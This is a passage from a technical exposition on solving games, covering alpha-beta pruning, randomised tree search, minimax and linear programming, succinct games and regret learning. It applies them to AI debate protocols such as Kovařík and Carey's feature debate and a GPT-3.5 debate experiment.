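If the shooter kicks only once, without seeing the dive, the tree has two branches, L and R, joined by a single information set. Backward induction would pick a kick to the right in branch L and a kick to the left in branch R, and give both branches the value 1. But the shooter has to kick left with the same probability $p$ in both. The kick scores with probability $1-p$ against a dive to the left and $p$ against a dive to the right, so the most the shooter can guarantee is 1/2.

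As in the coin game, the best strategy in one branch depends on the payoffs in the other. If a goal on the left were worth 3, the shooter could guarantee the smaller of $1-p$ and $3p$, which is largest at $p = 1/4$. The shooter should then kick right three quarters of the time instead of half, even in branch L, where the payoffs haven't changed.

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) avoids this problem by redefining a subgame as a group of subtrees that includes every position a player cannot distinguish from one already in the group. In the one-kick game, such a group has to contain both branches, so decomposition saves no work. In the argumentation game, every information set holds one position, so ordinary subtrees are enough.

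### Alpha-beta pruning

Backward induction reads every leaf, but an algorithm can usually find the root's value by reading far fewer. Suppose player 1's move A is worth 0.4, and player 2 has a reply to move B that leaves player 1 with 0.3. Move B is then worth at most 0.3, so the algorithm can skip player 2's other replies to it, however many positions they lead to.

Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It searches one line of play at a time and keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is the payoff player 1 can already guarantee by choosing differently earlier, and $\beta$ is the payoff to which player 2 can already limit player 1 by doing the same. Once the search shows that a position is worth at most $\alpha$ or at least $\beta$ to player 1, it stops examining that position, because one of the players has an earlier alternative that is at least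 as good.

To see how much this can save, take a tree with $b$ moves at every position and $d$ moves in every play, and so $b^d$ leaves. A method that finds the root's value $v$ has to establish two things:

- Player 1 can get at least $v$. This takes one strategy for player 1, with a single move at each of player 1's positions but all of player 2's replies. If player 1 moves first, the strategy leads to $b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ leaves.
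- Player 2 can hold player 1 to $v$. This takes one strategy for player 2, which leads to $b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ leaves.

The two strategies played against each other end at exactly one leaf, so that leaf counts for both. Any method must therefore read at least

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

leaves. (If $v$ is the best or worst payoff possible in the game, one of the two strategies is enough.) Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published this formula in 1975. Alpha-beta reads exactly this many leaves if it always tries the best move first. For even $d$, that is just under twice the square root of the total. In the earlier example of a debate with six turns and 20 possible arguments at each, it would read 15,999 of the 64 million leaves. With the worst ordering, it would read all of them.

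Good programs come fairly close to the best case. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured tournament programs for chess, Othello and checkers (*Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, 1994). At positions where the search could stop before trying every move, it could stop after the first move more than 90% of the time if the programs had searched deeply below the position. Near the leaves, the rate was still about 90% for chess and checkers, and 75% for Othello. Shallower searches and years of tuning helped these programs choose which move to try first. A solver for debates would need to be similarly good at guessing the strongest argument before checking it.

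Chance moves make pruning harder, because an average depends on all its parts. Ballard's solution is to use known limits on the payoffs. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10, a chance move has four equally likely results, and the first two are worth 5 and 3. The average must then lie between 2 and 7, which may be enough to skip the other two results. On the shallow trees that Ballard analysed, this saved 25–30% of the work. A version that first looks at one reply below each chance result saved more than half, even with moves in random order.

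### Searching in random order

A solver that knows nothing about which moves are good can try them in random order. The standard test case is a tree with two moves at every position and only wins and losses at the leaves. For any fixed order of search, some assignment of wins and losses forces the solver to read all $n$ leaves. In 1985, Marc Snir proposed evaluating one of the two moves at each position, chosen by coin toss, and looking at the other only if the first doesn't win.

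The expected cost follows from a short calculation. Let $W_h$ and $L_h$ be the expected number of leaves read at a position $h$ moves from the end, when the player to move is winning and losing respectively. A losing player has two moves that both hand the opponent a win, and the solver has to check both, so $L_h = 2W_{h-1}$. In the worst case, a winning player has only one winning move. The solver must evaluate that move, and half the time it evaluates the other one first, so $W_h = L_{h-1} + \tfrac12 W_{h-1}$. Together these give

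$$W_h = \tfrac12 W_{h-1} + 2W_{h-2}.$$

The solution grows by a factor of $(1+\sqrt{33})/4 \approx 1.686$ per level. Since $n = 2^h$, the search evaluates on the order of $n^{0.753}$ leaves. For a tree with a million leaves, that is roughly 35,000, compared with about 1,000 for a perfectly ordered search.

Saks and Wigderson (1986) proved in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees* that this exponent can't be improved, because every randomised method must evaluate at least this order of leaves in expectation on some assignment of wins and losses. *Probabilistic Analysis for Randomized Game Tree Evaluation* gives bounds showing that large overruns are also unlikely. For two-player zero-sum trees of any shape, *Randomized vs. deterministic decision tree complexity for read-once Boolean functions* (1991) gives a weaker lower bound of $n^{0.51}$ for randomised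 alpha-beta, which is just far enough above the square root to show that random ordering can't always match perfect ordering.

Randomising helps less when there are more moves. With $b$ moves, the growth factor per level is $(b-1+\sqrt{b^2+14b+1})/4$. For $b = 20$ this is about 11.3, compared with 4.5 for perfect ordering. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025) uses this growth factor as a benchmark for hard trees. *Weakly balanced multi-branching AND-OR trees* (Kurita, Shimizu and Suzuki, 2022) reconstructs proofs for these wider trees that Saks and Wigderson had left out.

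Average-case results look better, but they depend on how the random games are generated. Pearl, in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, assumed that the payoffs at the leaves are independent random numbers. With two moves per position, the number of leaves alpha-beta reads grows by a factor of about 1.618 per level, or as $n^{0.69}$. Boige and colleagues object that payoffs in real games aren't independent, since a winning position in chess tends to have many wins below it. They generate trees from the root down so that related positions have related values. In these trees, alpha-beta and the other algorithms seem to have the same growth rate asymptotically, but alpha-beta reads noticeably more leaves than one of them, Scout.

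### The judge's final belief in feature debate

In feature debate, the debater with the higher answer wants the judge's final belief $\hat f$ to be high and the other wants it to be low, so backward induction can work with the belief itself. If each debater makes $N$ arguments and the one who wants a high belief speaks first, optimal play leads to

$$\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}_N(w) = \max_{i_1}\,\min_{i_2}\cdots\max_{i_{2N-1}}\,\min_{i_{2N}}\ \hat f(w_{i_1},\ldots,w_{i_{2N}}),$$

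where $i_k$ is the feature revealed by the $k$-th argument. If the other debater speaks first, the maxima and minima change places, and Kovařík and Carey write the result as $\hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}_N(w)$.

The judge's decision depends only on which features have been revealed, not on their order, so the game has far fewer distinct positions than its tree has nodes. With 20 features and six turns, there are about 28 million possible debates, but a solver that stores its results needs to evaluate only 60,460 different sets of revealed features. The number of sets still grows exponentially with the length of the debate when there are many features to choose from.

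Speaking second is never a disadvantage: $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}_N(w) \le \hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}_N(w)$. Kovařík and Carey derive this from the fact that a maximum of minima can't exceed the corresponding minimum of maxima. The full proof needs one more step because debaters can't repeat a feature, and the opponent may already have used the one the second speaker planned to use.

We call the debaters High and Low because High wants the final belief to be high and Low wants it to be low. Suppose they have already revealed some set of features and each has $n$ arguments left. We compare the game in which High speaks next with the game in which Low does, and assume that the inequality holds for $n-1$ arguments. (For $n = 0$ the two games are the same.) Let $x$ be High's best argument when High speaks next. If Low speaks next instead, High can answer with $x$, or with any other feature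 if Low has just revealed $x$. In both cases, $x$ and one other feature have now been revealed, and Low speaks next with $n-1$ arguments left on each side. By assumption, this is at least as good for High as speaking next from the same position. Speaking next from that position is in turn at least as good for High as opening with $x$, because after that opening Low can choose the second feature that hurts High most.

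The small feature debate in the previous section had $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}_1 = 3/8$ and $\hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}_1 = 3/4$. If both answers lie between these numbers, say 0.4 and 0.7, the final belief always falls beyond both answers, on the second speaker's side. The second speaker then wins by the full distance between the answers, here 0.3, whichever answer they gave.

The advantage of speaking last can be close to the largest possible. Kovařík and Carey consider a longer version of the small debate, which asks whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd. There are many features, and all of them are 1, but the judge expects almost all to be 0. After each argument, the judge is nearly certain that no more 1s are coming, so each relevant feature swings the judge's belief that the number is odd from near 0 to near 1 or back, and the last speaker chooses the final belief. Kovařík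 and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a practical test. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

### Independent evidence

The order of the arguments does not matter when they are independent pieces of evidence. This is the case, for example, when the question is how likely a hypothesis is given all the features of the world, and those features are independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Kovařík and Carey consider independence a reasonable approximation for the pros and cons of a car, and a better one for survey answers from unconnected respondents.

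It is convenient to measure belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, revealing feature $j$ adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds,

$$\mathrm{ev}_j = \log \frac{P(w_j \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(w_j \mid \text{hypothesis false})},$$

whatever else has come out. The final belief is the starting log-odds plus the sum of the revealed amounts.

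Optimal play is then for each side to use its strongest remaining argument. If High always reveals the largest amount left, the $N$ largest amounts will all have been revealed by the end, whichever side revealed them. The other $N$ revealed amounts can't add up to less than the $N$ smallest. High can therefore guarantee at least the sum of the $N$ largest and the $N$ smallest, and by the same argument Low can hold High to that sum. This reasoning doesn't depend on the speaking order, so the second speaker has no advantage. The game can be solved by sorting the evidence instead of searching the tree. With 1,000 features and ten arguments each, the tree has nearly $10^{60}$ leaves, while sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons.

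Suppose the judge starts at log-odds 0, the available evidence is +2, +1, +0.5, −1.5 and −1, and each debater can make two arguments. High reveals +2 and +1, Low reveals −1.5 and −1, and the judge ends at 0.5, a probability of 0.62. All the evidence adds up to 1.0, a probability of 0.73. The judge ends below that, despite perfect play by the debaters and perfect reasoning by the judge, because neither debater revealed the +0.5.

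A short debate favours the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many weak ones, and can even lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten pieces of evidence are worth +0.5 each and two are worth −1 each. If each side makes two arguments, the total is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27, whereas the full evidence totals +3, or 0.95.

If debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the judge can bound the effect of what is missing, since no unused argument on either side is stronger than that side's last one. Kovařík and Carey use this to stop debates early, once the losing side can no longer change the outcome. They also use it to show that if at most $K$ features matter and the stronger of the two last arguments was worth $s$, the judge's final log-odds are within $s(K-2N)$ of the truth. In the example with five pieces of evidence, the bound is 1 and the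 actual gap is 0.5. In the example with twelve, the bound is 8, which is too loose to be useful to the judge.

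## The answering game and other zero-sum matrix games

Backward induction gives the value of each argumentation game, and these values fill the matrix that the debaters face when they choose their answers. Because the debaters choose simultaneously, solving the matrix requires linear programming rather than backward induction, and the solution may have them randomize over their answers.

### The minimax theorem

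Let $M$ be a matrix with a row for each of player 1's actions, a column for each of player 2's, and player 1's payoffs in the cells. If player 1 draws row $i$ with probability $x_i$ and player 2 draws column $j$ with probability $y_j$, player 1's expected payoff is $x^\top M y = \sum_{i,j} x_i M_{ij} y_j$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top M y = \min_y \max_x x^\top M y.$$

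On the left, player 1 has to announce a lottery before player 2 chooses one, and on the right, player 2 has to announce first. The theorem means that a player loses nothing by announcing a lottery, as long as its result stays secret. A player can lose a lot by announcing a single action. In the shoot-out with one kick, a shooter who announces a side never scores, and a keeper who announces a side always concedes. With lotteries, the shooter scores half the time, no matter who announces first.

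Once player 1 has fixed a lottery, player 2 has a best reply that is a single column, because a lottery over columns only averages their payoffs. So a lottery guarantees $v$ exactly when it earns at least $v$ against every column, and player 1 can find the best one by solving

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i M_{ij} \ge v \text{ for every column } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

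This is a linear program, a problem that maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Player 2's best lottery solves a similar program, which minimises the highest expected payoff that player 1 can get from any row. The two programs are duals of each other, so by the strong duality theorem of linear programming they have the same optimal value, and this equality implies the minimax theorem.

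### Symmetric games and a cycle of answers

In a symmetric game such as the answering game, swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the payoff. The value of such a game is always 0. If some lottery $x$ guaranteed player 1 more than 0, player 2 could use the same lottery, and the expected payoff would be $x^\top M x$. The terms $x_i M_{ij} x_j$ and $x_j M_{ji} x_i$ cancel, so this sum is 0, contradicting the guarantee. The same argument applies to player 2.

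Solving the answering game therefore means finding a lottery that doesn't lose on average to any single answer. Suppose there are three answers, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 1:

| Debater 1's answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every single answer loses to another, so a debater has to randomise. Let $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ be the probabilities. The lottery doesn't lose to A if $x_C \ge x_B/2$, to B if $x_A \ge x_C$, and to C if $x_B/2 \ge x_A$. Together these conditions give

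$$x_C \ge \tfrac{1}{2}x_B \ge x_A \ge x_C,$$

so all three quantities are equal, and the only optimal lottery is 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. In any cycle of three answers, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets half the probability because the margin between A and C is twice as large as the others.

Cycles are bad for accuracy. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting in a given world if optimal debaters can only produce a correct outcome. A cyclic answering game can't meet this standard unless all three answers are correct, because both debaters may pick the same wrong answer, which is then the outcome whatever they argue. The probability that both debaters pick A is 1/16, that both pick B is 1/4, and that both pick C is 1/16. If the answer with the positive margin always wins when the debaters' answers differ, optimal debaters produce A with probability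 5/16, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 3/16, so if only C is correct, the outcome is correct less than a fifth of the time.

### Why feature debate needs no lottery

Feature debate can't produce such cycles. Let $L$ be the judge's final belief when the debater with the higher answer speaks first, and $H$ the final belief when that debater speaks last, so that $L \le H$. For any answer $a$, define

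$$g(a) = |a - L| + |a - H|.$$

Suppose debater 1 answers $a$ and debater 2 answers $b$. The payoff to debater 1 is $|\hat f - b| - |\hat f - a|$, and the judge's final belief $\hat f$ is $L$ for one speaking order and $H$ for the other. Each order has probability 1/2, so debater 1 expects

$$\tfrac12\big(|L-b| - |L-a|\big) + \tfrac12\big(|H-b| - |H-a|\big) = \frac{g(b) - g(a)}{2}.$$

It doesn't matter which of the two answers is higher, because that only decides which speaking order leads to which belief.

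The function $g$ equals $H - L$ on the interval between $L$ and $H$, and outside it $g$ rises by 2 for each unit of distance from the interval. If $d(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to the interval, the payoff simplifies to $d(b) - d(a)$. Each answer therefore has a fixed penalty, its distance from the interval, and the answer with the smaller penalty wins by the difference. Every answer in the interval has penalty 0 and is optimal. If the rules allow no answer in the interval, the nearest allowed answer is optimal.

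For example, let $L = 0.2$ and $H = 0.6$, and let the allowed answers be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their penalties are 0.2, 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.4, which give this answering game:

| Debater 1's answer | Against 0 | Against 0.25 | Against 0.5 | Against 0.75 | Against 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
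| 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0 |

A debater can answer 0.25, 0.5 or any mixture of the two. When one debater picks 0.25 and the other picks 0.5, the last speaker wins, so the random speaking order decides the outcome. The true value matters only through its effect on $L$ and $H$. If the true value is 0.25, the debate is as likely to produce 0.5 as 0.25. If it is 0.75, the correct answer loses to both 0.25 and 0.5.

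Because the structure is simple, a solver needs only $L$ and $H$. Solving the game with a million allowed answers therefore takes hardly more work than with five, even though the full matrix would have a trillion cells.

### Every linear program is a symmetric game

Symmetric games in general are not an easy special case, even though their value is known in advance. George Dantzig showed in 1951 how to turn a linear program into a symmetric game, although his reduction left one case open.

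Take a program that maximises $c \cdot x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. Its dual minimises $b \cdot y$ subject to $A^\top y \ge c$ and $y \ge 0$. Whenever $x$ and $y$ satisfy their constraints, $c \cdot x \le y \cdot Ax \le b \cdot y$. So if we also find that $b \cdot y \le c \cdot x$, both solutions must be optimal. Dantzig's game has an action for each constraint, an action for each variable and one extra action, with the payoff matrix

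$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A & -b \\ -A^\top & 0 & c \\ b^\top & -c^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let an optimal lottery give the constraints the probabilities $y$, the variables $x$ and the extra action $t$. No row earns more than 0 against it, which means that

$$Ax \le t\,b, \qquad A^\top y \ge t\,c, \qquad b \cdot y \le c \cdot x.$$

If $t$ is positive, dividing $x$ and $y$ by $t$ gives optimal solutions to both programs.

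The program "maximise $x$ subject to $x \le 2$" becomes the cyclic game above with all payoffs doubled. The optimal lottery is again 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, with 1/2 on the variable and 1/4 on the extra action. Dividing the variable's probability by the extra action's probability gives $x = 2$.

The open case is $t = 0$, where the division is impossible. The program sometimes has no optimal solution in this case, but not always. For example, if the program asks for some $x \ge 1$, it has solutions, yet always playing the variable's action is an optimal strategy with $t = 0$. Ilan Adler resolved this case in 2013. Bernhard von Stengel later gave a more direct proof and extended Dantzig's game so that any optimal lottery can be used to find an optimal solution or determine that none exists.

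One way to repair the reduction is to limit the size of the solutions. Let $K$ be large enough that, if the program and its dual have optimal solutions, they have some whose variables add up to less than $K$. The enlarged program requires the variables in $x$ to sum to at most $K$ and has a new variable $s$ that loosens all the old constraints, with a penalty of $K$ per unit in the objective. The dual changes in the same way. Its old variables $y$ sum to at most $K$, and a new variable $w$ loosens its constraints with the same penalty. In the game for the enlarged program, $t = 0$ would force $x$ and $y$ to be 0, and then $s$ and $w$ too. But the probabilities add up to 1, so $t$ is always positive. The original program has an optimal solution exactly when $s$ and $w$ are both 0 in the resulting solution.

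An efficient method for solving symmetric games can therefore solve any linear program efficiently, including those used in scheduling, logistics and finance.

### The 2026 algorithm for linear programming

Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first to solve linear programs in polynomial time, so matrix games have been known to be in P since then. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the method is only weakly polynomial. When the numbers in the program have more digits, the method needs more arithmetic operations, and each operation also takes longer. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and the intermediate numbers stay reasonably short.

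The mathematician Stephen Smale made the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming the ninth problem on his list of great open problems. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) gave one for programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row, or at most two in each column. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one for all linear programs on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that this algorithm is deterministic and that the proof checker Lean has verified its key claims.

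A matrix game can now be solved in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the numbers of rows and columns. This could matter for debates with many chance moves, such as a judge's random interjections, because averaging at every turn can produce payoffs with very many digits. The result does not move any type of game into an easier complexity class, since matrix games were already in P, and it does not help when the matrix is too large to write down.

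On the same day, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method. The allowed solutions of a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the textbook simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI found solids on which the shortest path between some corners is longer than any polynomial bound allows. Huiberts concludes that no version of the method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time. She expects little practical effect because working programs slightly alter the numbers as they run, and she and her colleagues had already shown that this can make the method polynomial. She also puts the smallest counterexample in dimension $10^{10^{19}}$.

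OpenAI's work has also contributed to a new method for solving mean-payoff games, in which two players with perfect information move a token along the edges of a graph. Each edge has a payoff, and the players care about the long-run average. At some positions, chance may decide the move. The token can revisit positions and play never ends, so backward induction has no final positions to start from. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts one of OpenAI's constructions to solve these games in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the graph and $k$ is the number of chance positions. Without chance positions, the bound is polynomial. Earlier bounds for that case grew with the size of the payoffs, so a game with payoffs of a billion could take a thousand times as long to solve as one with payoffs of a million.

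The core of their method is an algorithm whose number of rounds doesn't depend on how many digits the game's numbers have. It works with a version of the game that slightly discounts later payoffs, keeps a strategy for each player, and computes what each strategy guarantees. Every round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. Halving alone would take more rounds for numbers with more digits, but every possible gap is a combination of the same fixed list of numbers with small whole-number coefficients. Lu and colleagues prove that such combinations fall into polynomially many ranges of magnitude. Halving takes the gap through each range in polynomially many rounds, and once the gap is below all the ranges, it must be exactly 0.

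The bound soon becomes useless as the number of chance positions grows, because each additional one squares the running time. Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for perfect-information games with chance among OpenAI's results. Lu and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint on long-run averages with the bound $2^{O((\log L)^2)}$, which is slightly more than polynomial in $L$, here the length of the input.

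### Answer sets too large to list

If an answer can be any string of 100 bits, the answering game has $2^{100}$ rows, and its matrix is too large for any linear-programming method to read. The natural input is then a rule for computing the payoffs. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2005) studies games in which a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, takes a row number and a column number and outputs the payoff. Applying this to debate assumes that someone can compute the value of the argumentation game for any given pair of answers.

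Finding the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard because linear inequalities can express each small step of a computation. An exponentially long computation needs exponentially many inequalities, but they follow a regular pattern, so a small circuit can compute any entry of the matrix. The exact value then encodes the result of the computation. Since P differs from EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact value. Exponential time is enough, because a solver can write out the whole matrix and solve the linear program.

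Approximation is easier because a short list of answers can replace a lottery over all of them. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let each player have $N$ actions, and let $x$ be an optimal lottery for player 1, with value $v$. Draw $k$ rows independently from $x$, and consider the lottery that picks one of these $k$ rows with equal probability. Against a given column, $x$ earns at least $v$ on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sampled rows average less than $v - \epsilon$ against that column is at most $e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for any of the $N$ columns is at most $N e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$, which is below 1 as soon as

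$$k > \frac{\ln N}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

So some list of $k$ rows must work against every column. With answers of 100 bits and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a list of 3,466 answers is enough, although there are more than $10^{30}$ possible answers.

The proof shows that a good list exists but not how to find one, since drawing the rows requires the optimal lottery. Fortnow and colleagues identified how hard the approximation problem is in terms of the class $S_2^P$. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that two opponents, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", can settle by each submitting a short document to a quick check without seeing the other's. If the correct answer is "yes", some document for "yes" wins against every document for "no", and the reverse holds if it is "no". Such a contest is much like a debate that ends as soon as the debaters have answered.

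To decide whether a game's value is above or below a threshold, one side can submit a short list of rows and the other a short list of columns, and the average payoff over all pairs is compared with the threshold. If the value is at least $\epsilon$ above the threshold, some list of rows keeps the average above it whatever the columns, and if the value is at least $\epsilon$ below, some list of columns keeps the average below it whatever the rows. Games with values closer to the threshold may get either verdict. Fortnow and colleagues therefore use promise-$S_2^P$, the version of the class that ignores such borderline inputs, and prove that approximating the value is complete for it.

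They also give a randomised algorithm that constructs near-optimal strategies in polynomial time, given a subroutine that answers NP questions. Approximation therefore takes polynomial time if P equals NP. The converse also holds, because $S_2^P$ contains NP. These results concern approximation to within a fixed amount. Finding the value to within a fixed percentage is harder under standard assumptions, because the value may be extremely small, but it can be done with polynomial memory.

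Knowing that the value of an answering game is 0 doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the debaters still have to find a good lottery. We can turn any circuit game $M$ into a symmetric game by having each player choose both a row and a column before a coin decides who plays the rows, just as a random speaking order makes the answering game symmetric. The choice $(i,j)$ then earns $\tfrac12 M_{il} - \tfrac12 M_{kj}$ on average against $(k,l)$. Suppose a lottery loses at most $\epsilon$ on average against any choice, and let $x$ and $y$ be its distributions over rows and columns. Then the most that any row earns against $y$ exceeds the least that $x$ earns against any column by at most $2\epsilon$. The value of $M$ and $x^\top M y$ both lie between these two numbers, so they differ by at most $2\epsilon$. Finding near-optimal lotteries for symmetric games would therefore let us approximate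 the value of any circuit game.

These results describe the worst case. Feature debate with 100-bit answers is still easy once $L$ and $H$ are known.

### Learning to answer from repeated debates

Debaters could learn from repeated play instead of analysing the payoffs. The standard measure of how well they learn is regret. After $T$ rounds, a player's regret is the highest total payoff they could have received by playing the same action in every round, against the opponent's actual actions, minus the total they did receive.

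If both players have low regret, their average play is close to optimal. Suppose that after $T$ rounds each player has regret at most $R$, and player 1 has earned an average of $u$ per round. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average lotteries. No row earns more than $u + R/T$ against $\bar y$, and $\bar x$ earns at least $u - R/T$ against every column. Both averages are therefore within $2R/T$ of optimal. If some method makes $R/T$ shrink towards 0, this argument also proves the minimax theorem without linear programming.

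Standard methods for keeping regret low update a weight for every action, which is impossible when every sentence of a language is an action. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore study players with a best-response oracle, a subroutine that takes the opponent's past play and returns the action that would have done best against it. A capable language model might serve as an approximate oracle.

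Even with an exact oracle, a debater who always plays the best reply to the past can have high regret. In the cyclic game above, an opponent can run the same calculation to predict the debater's answer and pick the one that beats it. The debater then loses at least 0.5 in every round. Since the game is symmetric, some fixed answer would have earned at least 0 in total, so the regret is at least $T/2$, or 0.5 per round. Cleverer uses of the oracle do better, but Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that reaching low average regret with such an oracle still takes time on the order of $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues express the result as a bound on regret, with $\sqrt N$ as the lowest that an efficient algorithm can achieve.

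Adding noise removes the obstacle. In a method that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2005, the oracle adds a random bonus to each action's past total and returns the action with the highest sum. The opponent can no longer predict the choice, but actions that have done badly are still rarely chosen. With bonuses of typical size $\sqrt{T/\ln N}$, the regret is $O(\sqrt{T \ln N})$ with one oracle call per round. For answers of 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, whereas $\sqrt N$ is about $10^{150}$. Chen and colleagues' algorithm achieves the same rate for internal regret, a stricter measure that matters mainly when the players' interests are not opposed.

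These bounds count each call to the oracle as a single step, so they leave out much of the difficulty, which lies in computing the oracle's answer. The noisy oracle must account for a separate random bonus for each of the $N$ actions, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that quickly.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 100 questions from the easy part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, and only the debaters could read the text. The debates lasted at most five rounds. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, and then either voted or asked the debaters to continue. The four versions of the experiment were:

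- a control in which all three models always chose the most likely next word;
- a version that added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities that each debater saw;
- a version in which the debaters sampled their words at random, at a temperature of 0.8;
- a combination of the noisy probabilities and the random sampling.

All three noisy versions produced more correct verdicts than the control, but only the combined version's improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$, one-tailed). The combined version also left fewer debates without a verdict ($p = 0.035$). The judge nearly always asked to continue, and its probabilities diverged clearly only in the fifth round, when it received a reminder to decide.

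This is weak evidence for the theory. A $p$-value of 0.045 would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three versions with the control. The experiment also fixed the answers in advance, so the debaters could randomise only their arguments. But the arguments in these debates form a game of perfect information, where optimal players do not need to randomise. If the noise did help GPT-3.5, it may have made the model's arguments more varied rather than its choices harder to predict.

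## Hidden information with perfect recall

When both debaters can see everything that bears on an argument, neither gains by randomising. Randomising can help when one debater knows something the other doesn't, such as whether an argument would survive scrutiny. The informed debater can then bluff, and the other has to decide how often to believe them. Backward induction can't solve such a game, but a computer can still solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if both players have perfect recall and may randomise.

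### A debate with bluffing

Suppose debater 1 has one argument left, which is sound with probability 1/2. Debater 1 privately learns whether it is sound, then withdraws or asserts it. If debater 1 withdraws the argument, debater 1 loses one point. If debater 1 asserts it, debater 2 either accepts or challenges it. If debater 2 accepts, debater 1 gains one point. If debater 2 challenges, debater 1 gains two points if the argument is sound and loses two points if it isn't. Debater 2's payoff is always the negative of debater 1's.

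The tree has 11 positions. Debater 2 can't distinguish the two positions that follow an assertion, so they form one information set. Backward induction fails here, as it did in the shoot-out with one kick, because it would have debater 2 accept sound arguments and challenge unsound ones, and debater 2 can't tell which kind it faces.

Debater 2's best reply depends on how often debater 1 bluffs, which in turn depends on how debater 2 replies. If debater 2 always accepts, debater 1 should always bluff, which earns 1. If debater 2 always challenges, debater 1 should never bluff, which earns 1/2 on average. But if debater 1 never bluffs, debater 2 does better by accepting. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, observe that no variant of the minimax search used in chess programs reproduces this kind of reasoning.

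Lotteries break the circle. Debater 1 should always assert a sound argument, since that earns at least 1. Let $b$ be the probability that debater 1 asserts an unsound one. Debater 1's expected payoff is then

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12\big(b - (1-b)\big) = b$$

if debater 2 accepts, and

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12\big(-2b - (1-b)\big) = \frac{1-b}{2}$$

if debater 2 challenges. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $b = 1/3$, so debater 1 can guarantee 1/3. If debater 2 challenges with probability $c$, a bluff earns $(1-c) - 2c = 1 - 3c$ on average. This equals the −1 from withdrawing when $c = 2/3$, and debater 1 then can't get more than 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3.

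Under optimal play, three quarters of the asserted arguments are sound, and at these odds debater 2 loses one point on average whether it accepts or challenges. It still challenges two thirds of all assertions, to deter debater 1 from bluffing more often. Debater 2 accepts one unsound argument in nine, but would accept none if it could see which were unsound.

As in the coin game, the best reply also depends on payoffs elsewhere in the tree. If withdrawing carried no penalty, debater 2 should challenge only a third of assertions.

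### From plans to sequences

One general method is to list every pure strategy of both players, put the expected payoffs in a matrix and solve the matrix by linear programming. This works well in the example because debater 1 has only four pure strategies and debater 2 has two. But if the argument could have any of 30 qualities instead of two, debater 1 would have $2^{30}$ pure strategies, more than a billion, even though the game tree would have only 151 positions.

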